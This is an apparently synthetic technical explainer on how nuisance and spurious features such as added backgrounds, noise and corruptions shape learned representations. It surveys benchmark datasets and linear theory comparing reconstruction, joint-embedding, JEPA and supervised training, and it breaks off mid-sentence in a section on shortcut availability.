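# High-variance nuisance features in learned representations: what controlled corruption benchmarks test

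## What a nuisance feature is and how researchers add one to a dataset

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits on a plain black background. Each image is 28 pixels on a side and has a label from 0 to 9. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) replaced the black with random grey dots, using a fresh pattern for every image, and trained classifiers on the result. The label still depends only on the digit's shape, but the dots fill most of the 784 pixels and account for much of the difference between images. A model trained on such images might learn the shapes and discard the dots, encode both but use only the shapes, or encode the dots so heavily that little of the shapes remains.

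Machine-learning researchers have built many datasets by taking a familiar one and adding variation unrelated to the task, such as backgrounds, noise, blur or extra digits. They then measure what a model learns. What it learns depends on how it trains and on seemingly minor details of the added variation. Researchers also use the same few words for rather different things, so the definitions matter more than usual.

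### Signal, nuisance and spurious features

A signal feature, or core feature, is a property of the input that determines the label or matters for the task, such as the shape of the digit in an MNIST image. A nuisance feature also affects the input but carries no information about the label. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) define a nuisance for a task y as a random variable n that is statistically independent of y. This means that I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They also prove that, for a discrete label, the input can always be written as x = f(y, n), a fixed function of the label and a nuisance. Plain MNIST therefore has nuisances too, such as variation in handwriting unrelated to the intended digit. Researchers who add a background to the images add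 another nuisance, whose properties they know.

The nuisance and the label are independent in the process that generates the data, but only approximately so in a finite training set. Among 10,000 images, the brightness of a given background pixel will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.01 with a given digit class, and there are hundreds of such pixels. Achille and Soatto warn that a classifier can overfit to such correlations between nuisances and labels in a particular training set.

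A spurious feature is an irrelevant property that correlates with the label in the training data, though the correlation may not hold in later data. For example, most photographs of waterbirds show water, but the water does not make the bird a waterbird. In statistics, "spurious" has a causal meaning, which *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates with the tide and the brightness of the night. The two rise and fall together because both follow the phase of the moon, but shifting the tide would not directly change the light. This correlation is spurious but stable, so it could still be useful. A spurious correlation becomes a problem when a model relies on it and is then applied to data where it no longer holds.

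*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. However, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) that most of the literature treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms. Treating them as synonyms does little harm as long as readers remember that a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a given model does not use.

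The same property can be a nuisance in one dataset and a spurious feature in another. The Squares dataset in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) is an example. Each image shows a small red square at a random position, and the task is to tell dark squares from bright ones. The brightness of the background also varies, and it is a nuisance when it is unrelated to the label. In the "poisoned" versions, the researchers tie background brightness to the label, which makes it a spurious feature. A classifier can then score well without using the square.

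### Representations, variance and probes

A neural network turns its input into a series of number lists, one per layer. The list at a chosen layer, often the last before the output, is the model's representation of that input. Variance measures how far a quantity spreads around its average, here over a set of inputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, use it to define how strongly a model represents a feature. They fit a linear regression that predicts the whole representation φ(x), with its average subtracted, from the value f(x) of one feature. The feature's share of the variance is then

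R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²,

where W holds the fitted regression weights and E is the average over inputs. An R² of 0.6 for the background would mean that knowing the background accounts for 60% of the spread in the representation.

A linear probe predicts a feature from a model's representation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, train a linear classifier on the activations of one layer while keeping the model frozen, so the probe measures the representation without changing it. Researchers can also train the probe to predict something other than the original task's labels, such as an image's background. If it predicts the background accurately, a linear rule can recover that information from the representation.

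How the model is trained also matters. In supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Training without labels needs some other target. One that recurs in work on nuisances is reconstruction, where the model must restore the original input from an altered copy. Larochelle and colleagues used an older, related method, the autoassociator, which compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reproduces it. In both methods, the model has to reproduce the random dots along with the rest of the image.

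In joint-embedding learning, the model receives two altered copies of one image, called views, and must give them matching representations while keeping the representations of different images apart. The random alteration that makes a view, such as cropping or a colour shift, is called an augmentation. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) studies contrastive learning of this type. A pattern of dots would help the model match two views only if the same pattern appeared in both.

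### Two questions and four datasets

The benchmarks differ in whether the added variation correlates with the label and in whether the altered images appear in training, testing, or both. Four well-known constructions differ on these points.

Larochelle and colleagues made their MNIST variations by sampling labelled digits, altering the images and keeping the labels. In one version, each background pixel takes a random value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. In another, the background is a random patch from one of 20 black-and-white pictures. The researchers discarded patches whose pixels varied little, so the nuisance always has some texture. Each version has 10,000 training, 2,000 validation and 50,000 test images, all altered in the same way. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) uses the original picture backgrounds alongside a new variant that blends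 35% digit with 65% unrelated photograph.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs along pixel-level outlines and pasted them onto new scenes, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the training counts as 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. For validation and testing, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. The background is thus a spurious feature in training and a nuisance at test time, and a model that relies on it will fail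 on the mismatched birds. Researchers can choose a different percentage, and *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version at 100%, with no mismatched birds in training.

ImageNet-9 is built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, then separated the objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. The most relevant of their eight variants are Mixed-Same, which gives each object a background from another image of its own class, and Mixed-Rand, which takes the background from a random class so that the background carries no information about the label. Both involve cutting and pasting, so comparing them controls for visible traces of editing. The background gap (BG-gap) is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The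 variants are mainly used to test finished models, although Xiao and colleagues also trained some models on them.

ImageNet-C leaves the composition of the picture alone and degrades its quality. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, from the families of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to ImageNet's validation images. Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corruptions in all, and the label never changes. They define corruption robustness as the average chance of a correct answer over corruptions c drawn from the set C,

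E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ),

where f is now the classifier. This differs from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that an attacker could devise. To make corruption types comparable, they add up a model's errors over the five severities and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early image network. They ask researchers not to train on these images, so ImageNet-C measures how far a nuisance that played no planned part in training upsets a finished model.

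| Dataset | Construction | What stays fixed | Correlation with the label | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST variations, by Larochelle and colleagues | Random pixels or picture patches behind the digit | Digit and label | None | Training and testing |
| Waterbirds, by Sagawa and colleagues | Birds pasted onto water or land scenes | Bird and label | Strong in training, none in testing | Training and testing |
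| ImageNet-9 (mixed variants), by Xiao and colleagues | Objects pasted onto backgrounds from other images | Object and label | Present in Mixed-Same, none in Mixed-Rand | Mainly testing |
| ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich | Graded noise, blur, weather and digital corruption | Underlying photograph and label | None | Testing only |

The scheme leaves out nuisances that are independent of the label but still destroy the signal, as when thick fog hides the object. In the *mnist+context dataset* of 2021, which places digits on noise or small photographs, researchers can adjust the digit's transparency, and a faint enough digit becomes ambiguous. Errors on such images may occur because the information is gone, in which case they are weak evidence of what the model learned.

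### Why researchers construct their data

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which properties a classifier should use, and the properties tend to change together. When researchers construct the data, they know the signal because they put it there, and they can vary one factor while holding the others fixed. Sometimes a fair test is only possible this way. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the Waterbirds test set because they controlled how it was generated, but they could not produce more of the rare cases for the other two datasets in their study, one of faces and one of sentence pairs.

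Larochelle and colleagues already used this control in 2007. Picture backgrounds differ from random dots in many ways, one being that neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to resemble each other. To isolate that property, they generated six further sets of backgrounds and varied the correlation between neighbouring pixels in steps. Every pixel kept the same uniform distribution, and therefore the same variance, so any difference in accuracy across the six sets had to come from how the pixels varied together.

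Later designs let researchers control more properties of the data. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) adds a bright marker to MNIST images, with separate settings for how often the marker appears and how closely it follows the label. In one arrangement, the four training sets contain the same digit images and the same deliberately flipped labels, so they differ only in the marker. Chen and colleagues attach a random integer to each photograph as extra input channels, which lets them set the amount of competing information in bits. For their main experiments, Hermann and colleagues generate synthetic inputs from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They set each feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily a model can extract it). For example, they can make a feature more available by making it larger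 in the input.

Corruptions are also convenient because every altered image has a clean version to compare it with. In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) applied 11 corruptions at five severities to test images of blood cells, then subtracted the representation of each clean image from that of its corrupted version. The difference is the corruption's effect on the representation. In their baseline network, which represents each image with 512 numbers, 11 directions held more than 90% of the variance the corruptions added.

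### Three meanings of "dominate"

Researchers often write that a nuisance or a shortcut dominates, and they can mean any of three things. A feature may account for most of the representation's variance, which Lampinen and colleagues measure. It may crowd out other features until a probe can no longer decode them, which Chen and colleagues call feature suppression. Or it may drive the model's output, which Hermann and colleagues measure by comparing how closely a model's decisions follow the shortcut versus the core feature.

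Two features that a network has learned equally well can take up very different shares of the variance in its representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 bits, an easy one (the value of a single bit) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other bits is odd). Tests on new strings confirmed that the networks had learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one did.

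*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that a representation can contain a nuisance feature that the classifier doesn't use. The construction adds the nuisance to any classifier's representation as an extra coordinate and gives that coordinate zero weight in the output layer. The classifier's outputs and accuracy stay the same, but a probe can now easily recover the nuisance. Recovering the background from a Waterbirds model with a probe therefore shows only that the background is in the representation. Testing whether the model's answers depend on the background requires changing it and checking whether the answers change.

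## Theory without labels: when variance decides what is learned

Without labels, nothing in the training data marks the digit as important and the dots behind it as irrelevant. The model therefore fills its representation with the features that help most with a substitute task, such as restoring the original image. In linear models, which only multiply their input by matrices, researchers can calculate exactly which features those are.

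### Principal components and the linear autoencoder

In this example, each input has two coordinates, a signal and a nuisance. The signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and its sign is the label. The nuisance is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 9, independent of the label. The representation can hold only one number.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to compress data into fewer numbers. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on, and it keeps the first few. In the example, a one-number summary has the form

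z = a × signal + b × nuisance, with a² + b² = 1.

The two coordinates are independent, so the variance of z is a² + 9b². This is largest when a = 0 and b = 1, so PCA keeps the nuisance and drops the signal. It retains 90% of the variance, but a linear probe on z predicts the label no better than chance.

A linear autoencoder gives the same result. Its encoder multiplies the input by one matrix to get k numbers, its decoder multiplies those by another matrix to reconstruct the input, and training minimises the squared error. Keeping the nuisance leaves an error of 1 (the lost signal), while keeping the signal leaves an error of 9. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, recall Baldi and Hornik's classic result that the encoder extracts the top k principal components at every global minimum, and that the training objective has no other local minima.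 Longer or more careful training would therefore not recover the label, because the autoencoder with the lowest possible error loses it completely.

Something similar happens in ordinary photographs without added noise. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split images into a high-variance part and a low-variance part, then trained and tested a small image classifier on each part separately. The low-variance part gave higher accuracy at every split they tried, across numerous datasets. They also argue that reconstruction training learns the low-variance part late, because the variance of natural images falls exponentially from one principal direction to the next. High variance is thus a poor guide to what matters for recognition, although nobody has shown that the high-variance part of these photographs is independent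 of the label, as it is in the example.

### Adding views to the picture

PCA uses no augmentations, but most modern methods that learn without labels depend on them. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out what linear models learn with augmentations, for both reconstruction and joint-embedding. Each training input is a clean input x plus Gaussian noise γ. The clean input varies in exactly k directions, the noise varies only in the remaining ones, and the representation has k dimensions, just enough to capture x. Each image keeps the same draw of γ throughout training, as each MNIST image with random dots keeps its own pattern.

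An augmentation then adds two further kinds of noise to this corrupted image:

τ(x + γ) = x + γ + θ + αγ′.

Here θ is generic noise standing for the usual augmentations. The term γ′ is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the nuisance, and its strength is set by α, which Van Assel and colleagues call the alignment between augmentation and nuisance. At α = 0 the augmentation is not designed to imitate the nuisance, and at α = 1 it adds as much new nuisance as the image already had. If the nuisance were fog, a positive α would mean adding random extra fog to every view.

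In the reconstruction method, the model receives τ(x + γ) and must restore x + γ. This target still contains the original nuisance γ, because the clean image x is unknown without outside information. The joint-embedding method matches the representations of two views produced by τ, while requiring each number in the representation to have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others. Without this constraint, the encoder could succeed by mapping every image to the same point. Popular methods such as VICReg use a penalty with a similar effect.

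Both problems have exact solutions. Let C be the covariance matrix of the corrupted data and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise that the augmentation adds. For reconstruction, the solution keeps the directions with the k largest singular values of C(C + Σ)^(−1/2). For joint-embedding, it keeps those with the k largest eigenvalues of (C + Σ)^(−1/2) C (C + Σ)^(−1/2). When signal, nuisance and augmentation all vary along the same set of perpendicular axes, as Van Assel and colleagues assume, each axis simply gets a score. For an axis with data variance c and augmentation variance a, the scores are

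reconstruction: c² / (c + a)

joint-embedding: c / (c + a).

(The singular value for reconstruction is the square root of the score given here, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

The reconstruction score is the squared error that the model removes by keeping the axis. Suppose the axis has data variance c and augmentation noise variance a, and the model multiplies the noisy value by m to estimate the original. The expected error is c(1 − m)² + am², which is smallest at m = c/(c + a), where it equals ca/(c + a). Ignoring the axis gives an error of c, so keeping it reduces the error by c²/(c + a). The joint-embedding score is the correlation between two views on the same axis. This correlation has no units, so multiplying both the data and the augmentation noise on an axis by ten leaves it unchanged, whereas the reconstruction score grows a hundredfold.

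### How much alignment each method needs

A method succeeds when every signal axis outscores every nuisance axis. Van Assel and colleagues turn this into thresholds on α that hold in the limit of infinite data. Let s be the variance of a signal axis, v the variance of a nuisance axis, and t the variance that the generic noise θ adds to whichever axis is in question. Reconstruction learns the same representation from corrupted data as from clean data if and only if

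α² > max over nuisance axes of ( v/η² − t/v − 1 ), where η = min over signal axes of s/√(s + t).

For joint-embedding the condition is

α² > max over nuisance axes of ( (1 − δ)/δ − t/v ), where δ = min over signal axes of s/(s + t).

The score of the weakest signal axis is η² under reconstruction and δ under joint-embedding. The maximum corresponds to the nuisance axis that requires the most alignment. The term t/v reduces the alignment required, because generic noise that falls on a nuisance axis has part of the same effect. If the right-hand side is negative, the method needs no alignment.

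Suppose the two-coordinate example also has an augmentation that adds noise of variance 0.25 to the signal coordinate and no generic noise to the nuisance. The signal then scores 1/1.25 = 0.8 under both methods, which agree only because the signal has variance 1. The nuisance, with variance v, scores v/(1 + α²) under reconstruction and 1/(1 + α²) under joint-embedding. For the signal to score higher, joint-embedding needs α above 0.5 whatever the value of v. Reconstruction needs α² above v/0.8 − 1, so α must exceed about 3.2 when v is 9, and no alignment is necessary when v is 0.5.

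| Nuisance variance | α | Nuisance score, reconstruction | Kept by reconstruction | Nuisance score, joint-embedding | Kept by joint-embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9.00 | Nuisance | 1.00 | Nuisance |
| 9 | 0.6 | 6.62 | Nuisance | 0.74 | Signal |
| 9 | 3.3 | 0.76 | Signal | 0.08 | Signal |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Signal | 1.00 | Nuisance |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.37 | Signal | 0.74 | Signal |

At α = 0, joint-embedding keeps the nuisance in both cases, even when the nuisance has only half the variance of the signal. This is because the nuisance is identical in the two views, while the augmentation slightly disturbs the signal. Joint-embedding discards what differs between views and has no built-in ability to recognise irrelevant variation, so the views must be made to differ in the nuisance.

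Van Assel and colleagues also derive when each method needs less alignment than the other. Reconstruction needs less if every nuisance variance is below η²/δ, and joint-embedding needs less if every nuisance variance is above it. With a single signal axis, η²/δ equals the variance of the signal, here 1. If some nuisance variances are below this threshold and others are above it, the result does not show which method is better.

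They therefore recommend joint-embedding for data with strong irrelevant variation, which they consider typical of real datasets. But this recommendation depends on how one measures alignment. Since α is relative to the nuisance's own spread, α = 0.5 means adding variance 2.25 to a nuisance of variance 9, but 225 to a nuisance of variance 900. An ordinary augmentation has a fixed strength that does not increase with the variance of an unidentified nuisance. Suppose it adds noise of variance 1 to both coordinates. The joint-embedding scores are then 0.5 for the signal and 0.9 for the nuisance of variance 9, so joint-embedding also favors the high-variance coordinate. It avoids this preference only if the augmentation's strength scales with the nuisance's spread.

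### Why more data helps only when there are labels

The thresholds are derived assuming infinite data, so collecting more images cannot lower them. By contrast, Van Assel and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, a linear model trained on labels reaches the same solution as it would on clean data, whatever the value of α.

A linear model trained on labels weights the nuisance only to the extent that it covaries with the labels in the sample. The true covariance is zero, so the sample covariance tends to shrink as examples are added, and any weight on the nuisance shrinks with it. In the example, with labels coded as +1 and −1, the sample covariance is typically around 0.3 with 100 examples and 0.03 with 10,000. Examples that share a label but have different nuisance values show that the nuisance is irrelevant.

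An autoencoder is trained without labels, so more data only improve its estimates of the two variances. Because the nuisance has the larger true variance, 9 compared with 1, these better estimates make the autoencoder more certain to favour it. Joint-embedding has the same problem at α = 0. The nuisance value differs between images, but the two views of each image share it, and the method learns by matching those views. Strong alignment works for all three methods even with a fixed number of examples, because a large enough α drives the nuisance's score, or its weight in the supervised model, towards zero.

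### Predicting a representation instead of the pixels

The closed-form solutions describe the result of training but not how training reaches it. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) follows the course of training in two methods that predict one view from another. The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides parts of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts an encoder's representation of the missing part.

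The analysis covers deep linear networks, in which the encoder is a product of L matrices. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently. Each feature has a variance σ² in the first view and a covariance λ between the two views. The ratio ρ = λ/σ² is the feature's regression coefficient, which is the change in the best linear prediction of its value in the second view when its value in the first view increases by one unit. When the feature has the same variance in both views, ρ is also the correlation between its two values, which equals the joint-embedding score c/(c + a).

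Under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights, the encoder's weight w on a feature changes over training time as follows:

JEPA: dw/dt = λ ( w^(3 − 1/L) − w³/ρ )

MAE: dw/dt = λ ( w^(2 − 1/L) − w³/ρ ).

The equations differ in one exponent. An MAE predicts the feature at its original size, whereas a JEPA's target has passed through the encoder and so has an extra factor w. In a JEPA, a feature with a small weight therefore has a small target, so its weight grows more slowly. Training stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, at w = ρ^L for JEPA and w = ρ^(L/(L+1)) for MAE.

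In the two-coordinate example, suppose the signal has regression coefficient 0.9 and the nuisance 0.5, with variances 1 and 9 as before, and the encoder has five layers. The JEPA's final weights are 0.59 for the signal and 0.03 for the nuisance, and the MAE's are 0.92 and 0.56. Given its larger variance in the input, the nuisance makes up about 77% of the variance in the MAE's representation and about 2% in the JEPA's. The JEPA's advantage depends on depth, because with a one-layer encoder its weights would be 0.9 and 0.5, and the nuisance would make up most of the variance in its representation too.

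Depth also affects which features the network learns first. Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks on Gaussian data in which the features with high covariance had low regression coefficients. The MAE learned the high-covariance features first, and the JEPA learned the features in the reverse order. However, the leading term in their formula for learning time depends only on covariance for both methods. For JEPA, the regression coefficient enters through a correction of relative size ε^(1/L), where ε is the starting weight and L is the number of layers. With ε = 0.001, the correction factor is about 0.03 for two layers and 0.25 for five. Covariance therefore largely sets the order for JEPA as well when the network is shallow and its starting weights are very close to zero.

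"Noisy" in the paper's title refers only to features that the first view predicts poorly in the second. A background that stays the same in both views has ρ = 1, and the JEPA gives it full weight. Littwin and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to spurious features and to features that change slowly over time.

More recently, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same ratio in a different way. In *Drive vs. Decay*, they studied which directions of a linear JEPA grow when its weights start near zero, and which collapse. For each direction, they multiply a factor from the data by a factor from the predictor (the part of the network that maps one representation to the other). The data factor is the covariance between views divided by the variance of the input view, which is again a regression coefficient. A direction grows if the product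 exceeds 1, and collapses if it is below 1, even if the direction has high variance. The researchers confirmed this boundary in more than 800 small models trained on tabular data. Those experiments measured whether representations collapsed, but did not test a known nuisance against a known signal.

### The simulation on MNIST

Van Assel and colleagues checked their theorems with linear models on MNIST. They used PCA to reduce the digit images to 50 numbers and appended 50 numbers of Gaussian noise. The variances of the noise components ranged from 0 to 1,000 in the weak-noise condition and up to 1,000,000 in the strong-noise condition. The generic part of the augmentation had variances of up to 10,000 in both conditions. They varied the number of images and the alignment α, computed each method's representation from the exact solutions, and trained a linear probe on it to predict the digit.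 They then measured the difference in probe loss between representations learned from clean and from corrupted data, where zero means that the added noise had no effect on the loss.

The error of the model trained on labels approached zero as either the sample size or the alignment α grew, under both weak and strong noise. Joint-embedding needed a minimum alignment even under weak noise, but stronger noise harmed it little. Reconstruction worked well under weak noise at any alignment, but its performance deteriorated under strong noise, and larger samples did not fix this. The same patterns appeared on images of clothing, handwritten Japanese characters and measurements of gene activity in single cells.

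This experiment confirms that results proved for infinite data already appear in samples of realistic size and hold when the signal has the uneven variances of real images. It tests little else, because the noise had its own 50 coordinates, as the theory requires, and the models were computed directly from the formulas being tested, not trained gradually. Everything in the 50 retained components of the clean images also counts as signal, even variation in handwriting that has no bearing on the digit. Evidence about ordinary neural networks has to come from other experiments. For example, Van Assel and colleagues trained deep networks on corrupted photographs, and reconstruction again lost more accuracy than joint-embedding.

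### Where the assumptions matter

Signal and nuisance often overlap, although it is convenient to assume that they occupy separate directions. Random dots behind a digit fall on pixels where another digit would have a stroke, so part of their variation lies along the same directions as variation in the digits' shapes. A linear encoder can't remove such dots without losing some of the digit, and an augmentation that adds more dots also damages the signal. Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this case, and give the example of a strong spatter effect on photographs, which may destroy the features that the model should learn.

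The analyses of JEPAs make a related assumption, that the variances within a view and the covariances between views have the same axes. Littwin and colleagues expect realistic data to depart from it significantly. De Melo Costa and colleagues consider it mild when the masking is light and the data are normalised, and they derive weaker guarantees that don't require it.

Masking does not work quite like added noise. Bisulco and colleagues solved the linear masked autoencoder exactly and found that it favours features that recur across patches of the image, because the visible patches can then help to restore the hidden ones. If the patches are uncorrelated, the solution is the same as the plain autoencoder's. In the two-coordinate example, with each coordinate as its own patch, a masked autoencoder would keep the nuisance at any masking rate.

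The outcome can change if the signal appears in several patches. Suppose four patches each carry a copy of the signal with variance 1, and a fifth carries the nuisance with variance 9. PCA still keeps the nuisance, because the four copies have a total variance of only 4. A masked autoencoder that hides half the patches on average also keeps the nuisance, which reduces squared error by 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the signal. If it hides 90% of them, the reductions are 0.90 for the nuisance and 1.23 for the signal, so it keeps the signal. A masked autoencoder might therefore handle independent random dots better than the additive theory suggests, because one dot does not help predict another. It would not have this advantage with image backgrounds, whose neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

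A non-linear autoencoder could keep both the signal and the nuisance in its single number, which a linear one cannot do. For example, it could store z = 100 × signal + nuisance. Because the nuisance has a standard deviation of 3, the sign of z reveals the signal, and subtracting 100 when z is positive or adding 100 when it is negative recovers the nuisance almost without error. Even a linear probe could read the label from z. Training might not find this code, but the proof that the label must disappear holds only for linear models. As Bisulco and colleagues point out, a linear autoencoder also responds only to variances and correlations between pairs of inputs, so it misses any more complicated regularity that could distinguish a digit from its background.

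The theory of Van Assel and colleagues also assumes that the representation has exactly as many numbers as there are signal directions, a count nobody knows for a real dataset. If the representation in the original example had two numbers, PCA would keep both coordinates. The nuisance would still dominate the variance, at 90%, but a probe would recover the label perfectly. How many extra numbers a model needs depends on how many directions the nuisance occupies. A background of random dots varies independently at every pixel and can occupy hundreds of directions, so a few extra numbers would do little to preserve the digit.

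## Theory with labels: why irrelevant features are still learned

A linear model trained on labels puts less and less weight on an independent nuisance feature as the number of examples grows. Neural networks do this less reliably, and two theories try to explain why. Feature contamination attributes the learning of nuisance features to neurons that respond to only one class. The availability account explains why a network may rely on a shortcut more than the shortcut's predictive value warrants.

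### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, wanted to know why networks trained to copy a robust model's representations do not inherit its robustness. They built a data model that rules out spurious correlation as the explanation. Each input is a sum of feature vectors m_j, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another:

x = Σ over core features of y z_j m_j + Σ over background features of z_j m_j.

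The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the strength z_j of each feature is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Core features change sign with the label, while background features do not. A classifier could therefore label every example correctly by adding up the core coordinates. At test time the core features behave as before, but every background strength lies between −1 and 0.

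The classifier is a two-layer network. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The second layer adds these outputs using fixed positive or negative weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts weights in small steps after each batch of examples, trains the first layer on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y h(x)), where y is the label (1 or −1) and h(x) is the network's output. The loss is zero once the output has the same sign as the label and a size of at least 1.

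Take a neuron with a positive output weight, early in training. Each example of class +1 that activates the neuron adds a small multiple of itself to the neuron's weights, and each such example of class −1 subtracts one. On a core feature, both classes push the same way, because the feature's own sign also flips with the label. On a background feature they push in opposite directions. If the background strength averages 0.5 and the classes are balanced, the average pull on the background weight, leaving out constant factors, is

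linear neuron: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

ReLU neuron active only for class +1: 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

A linear neuron receives an update from every example, so the updates from the two classes cancel. A ReLU neuron receives no update from an example on which it outputs zero, so the updates from class −1 cannot cancel those from class +1.

The core features make the neuron one-sided. As its core weights grow, they raise the weighted sum for class +1 and lower it for class −1, until the neuron is active almost only for class +1. Neurons with negative output weights specialise in class −1 in the same way, and also acquire positive background weights.

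Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons in a large network end up with substantial total weight on both core and background features. The loss then approaches zero on the training distribution but not on the shifted distribution. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, does not prevent this at the strengths the theorem allows. If the neurons are linear instead of ReLU, the background weights stay near their tiny starting values. Simulations with 32 core features, 32 background features and 256 neurons showed the same difference between ReLU and linear networks.

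### What the shift does to a contaminated network

During training, the background adds a positive amount to each neuron's sum. If the core and background features each contribute 0.5, the total is 1. After the shift, the background contributes −0.5 and the total falls to 0, so the neuron outputs 0 and the core features, though unchanged, no longer contribute to the output.

The theorem measures this damage as loss, and a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If the neurons for the two classes are exact mirror images, with opposite core weights and identical background weights, the neurons for the correct class always receive the larger sum. A background shift can then shrink the output to zero, where the loss is 1, but it cannot give the output the wrong sign. Trained networks are less symmetrical, and when the main contributions vanish, small remaining differences between neurons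 may determine the answer. Accuracy could therefore plausibly fall, but the theorem does not show by how much.

The argument also holds only if the background has a nonzero mean. If the strengths averaged zero, the pull on the ReLU neuron would be roughly 0 − 0, as it would be for a linear neuron. It might not be exactly zero, because whether the ReLU neuron is active depends slightly on the background. Practitioners often subtract the average from their inputs, which would remove the effect from the first layer. The effect could return in later layers, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean whenever the neuron is sometimes active.

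The modelled shift is also severe, because every background feature reverses its sign at once and the changes add up within each neuron instead of averaging out. Replacing one background with another from the same distribution would leave the expected loss close to zero. The MNIST digits on random dots are an example. The dots have the same distribution in training and testing, so a network with contaminated neurons could still do well on that test. To expose those neurons, researchers would have to change the dots' average brightness at test time.

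Zhang and colleagues relaxed several of their assumptions in further simulations. They used four activation functions, added trainable biases, replaced SGD with the optimiser AdamW, and made the relation between core features and label non-linear. The networks learned the background features in every case.

The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. The researchers padded images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, with brick-red pixels unrelated to the label. They trained a 32-layer network on the padded images, visualised the features in a late layer, and found red areas that were absent after training on the original images. This suggests that the network encoded the padding, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the padding affected its answers. In trained image models, most neurons responded strongly to only a few classes, as the theory requires, but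 this was already true before training in the later layers of one model and all the measured layers of another.

If contamination is the problem, it may be unnecessary to remove every trace of the background. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on very diverse data keeps uncorrelated features but arranges them linearly, so that they no longer interfere with the core features. They tested this with CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images, on PACS, a dataset of seven object categories in four styles. A linear probe identified the style from a CLIP network's representation with an error of 0.19%, compared with 1.02% for a similar network trained only on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS. The CLIP network was also more accurate at naming the objects in sketches, the style left out of the other network's training, at 85.7% against 76.5%. The two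 networks differ in many ways besides how their features are arranged, so the result is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't establish it. It does show that style can be easier to read from the representation of a more robust model.

### Predictivity against availability

In the work of Hermann and colleagues, the irrelevant feature does predict the label, only less reliably than the core feature does. The two hidden numbers behind each input, a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c, depend on the label y:

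z_s = y μ_s + noise, z_c = y μ_c + noise.

Both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1, and in the main experiments their correlation is 0.6. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, so μ controls it. Setting μ ≈ 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and μ ≈ 1.04 gives 0.85.

Hermann and colleagues multiply each value by its own random unit vector w, scale the result by an amplification factor α, and add the two:

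x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

The input x has 100 coordinates. A larger α raises the feature's availability without changing its predictivity. Nesting a feature, which means passing it through layers of a random non-linear network, makes it harder to recover.

To measure what a trained model uses, they test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, including many in which the two features disagree. With decisions ŷ coded as 0 or 1 and n test points,

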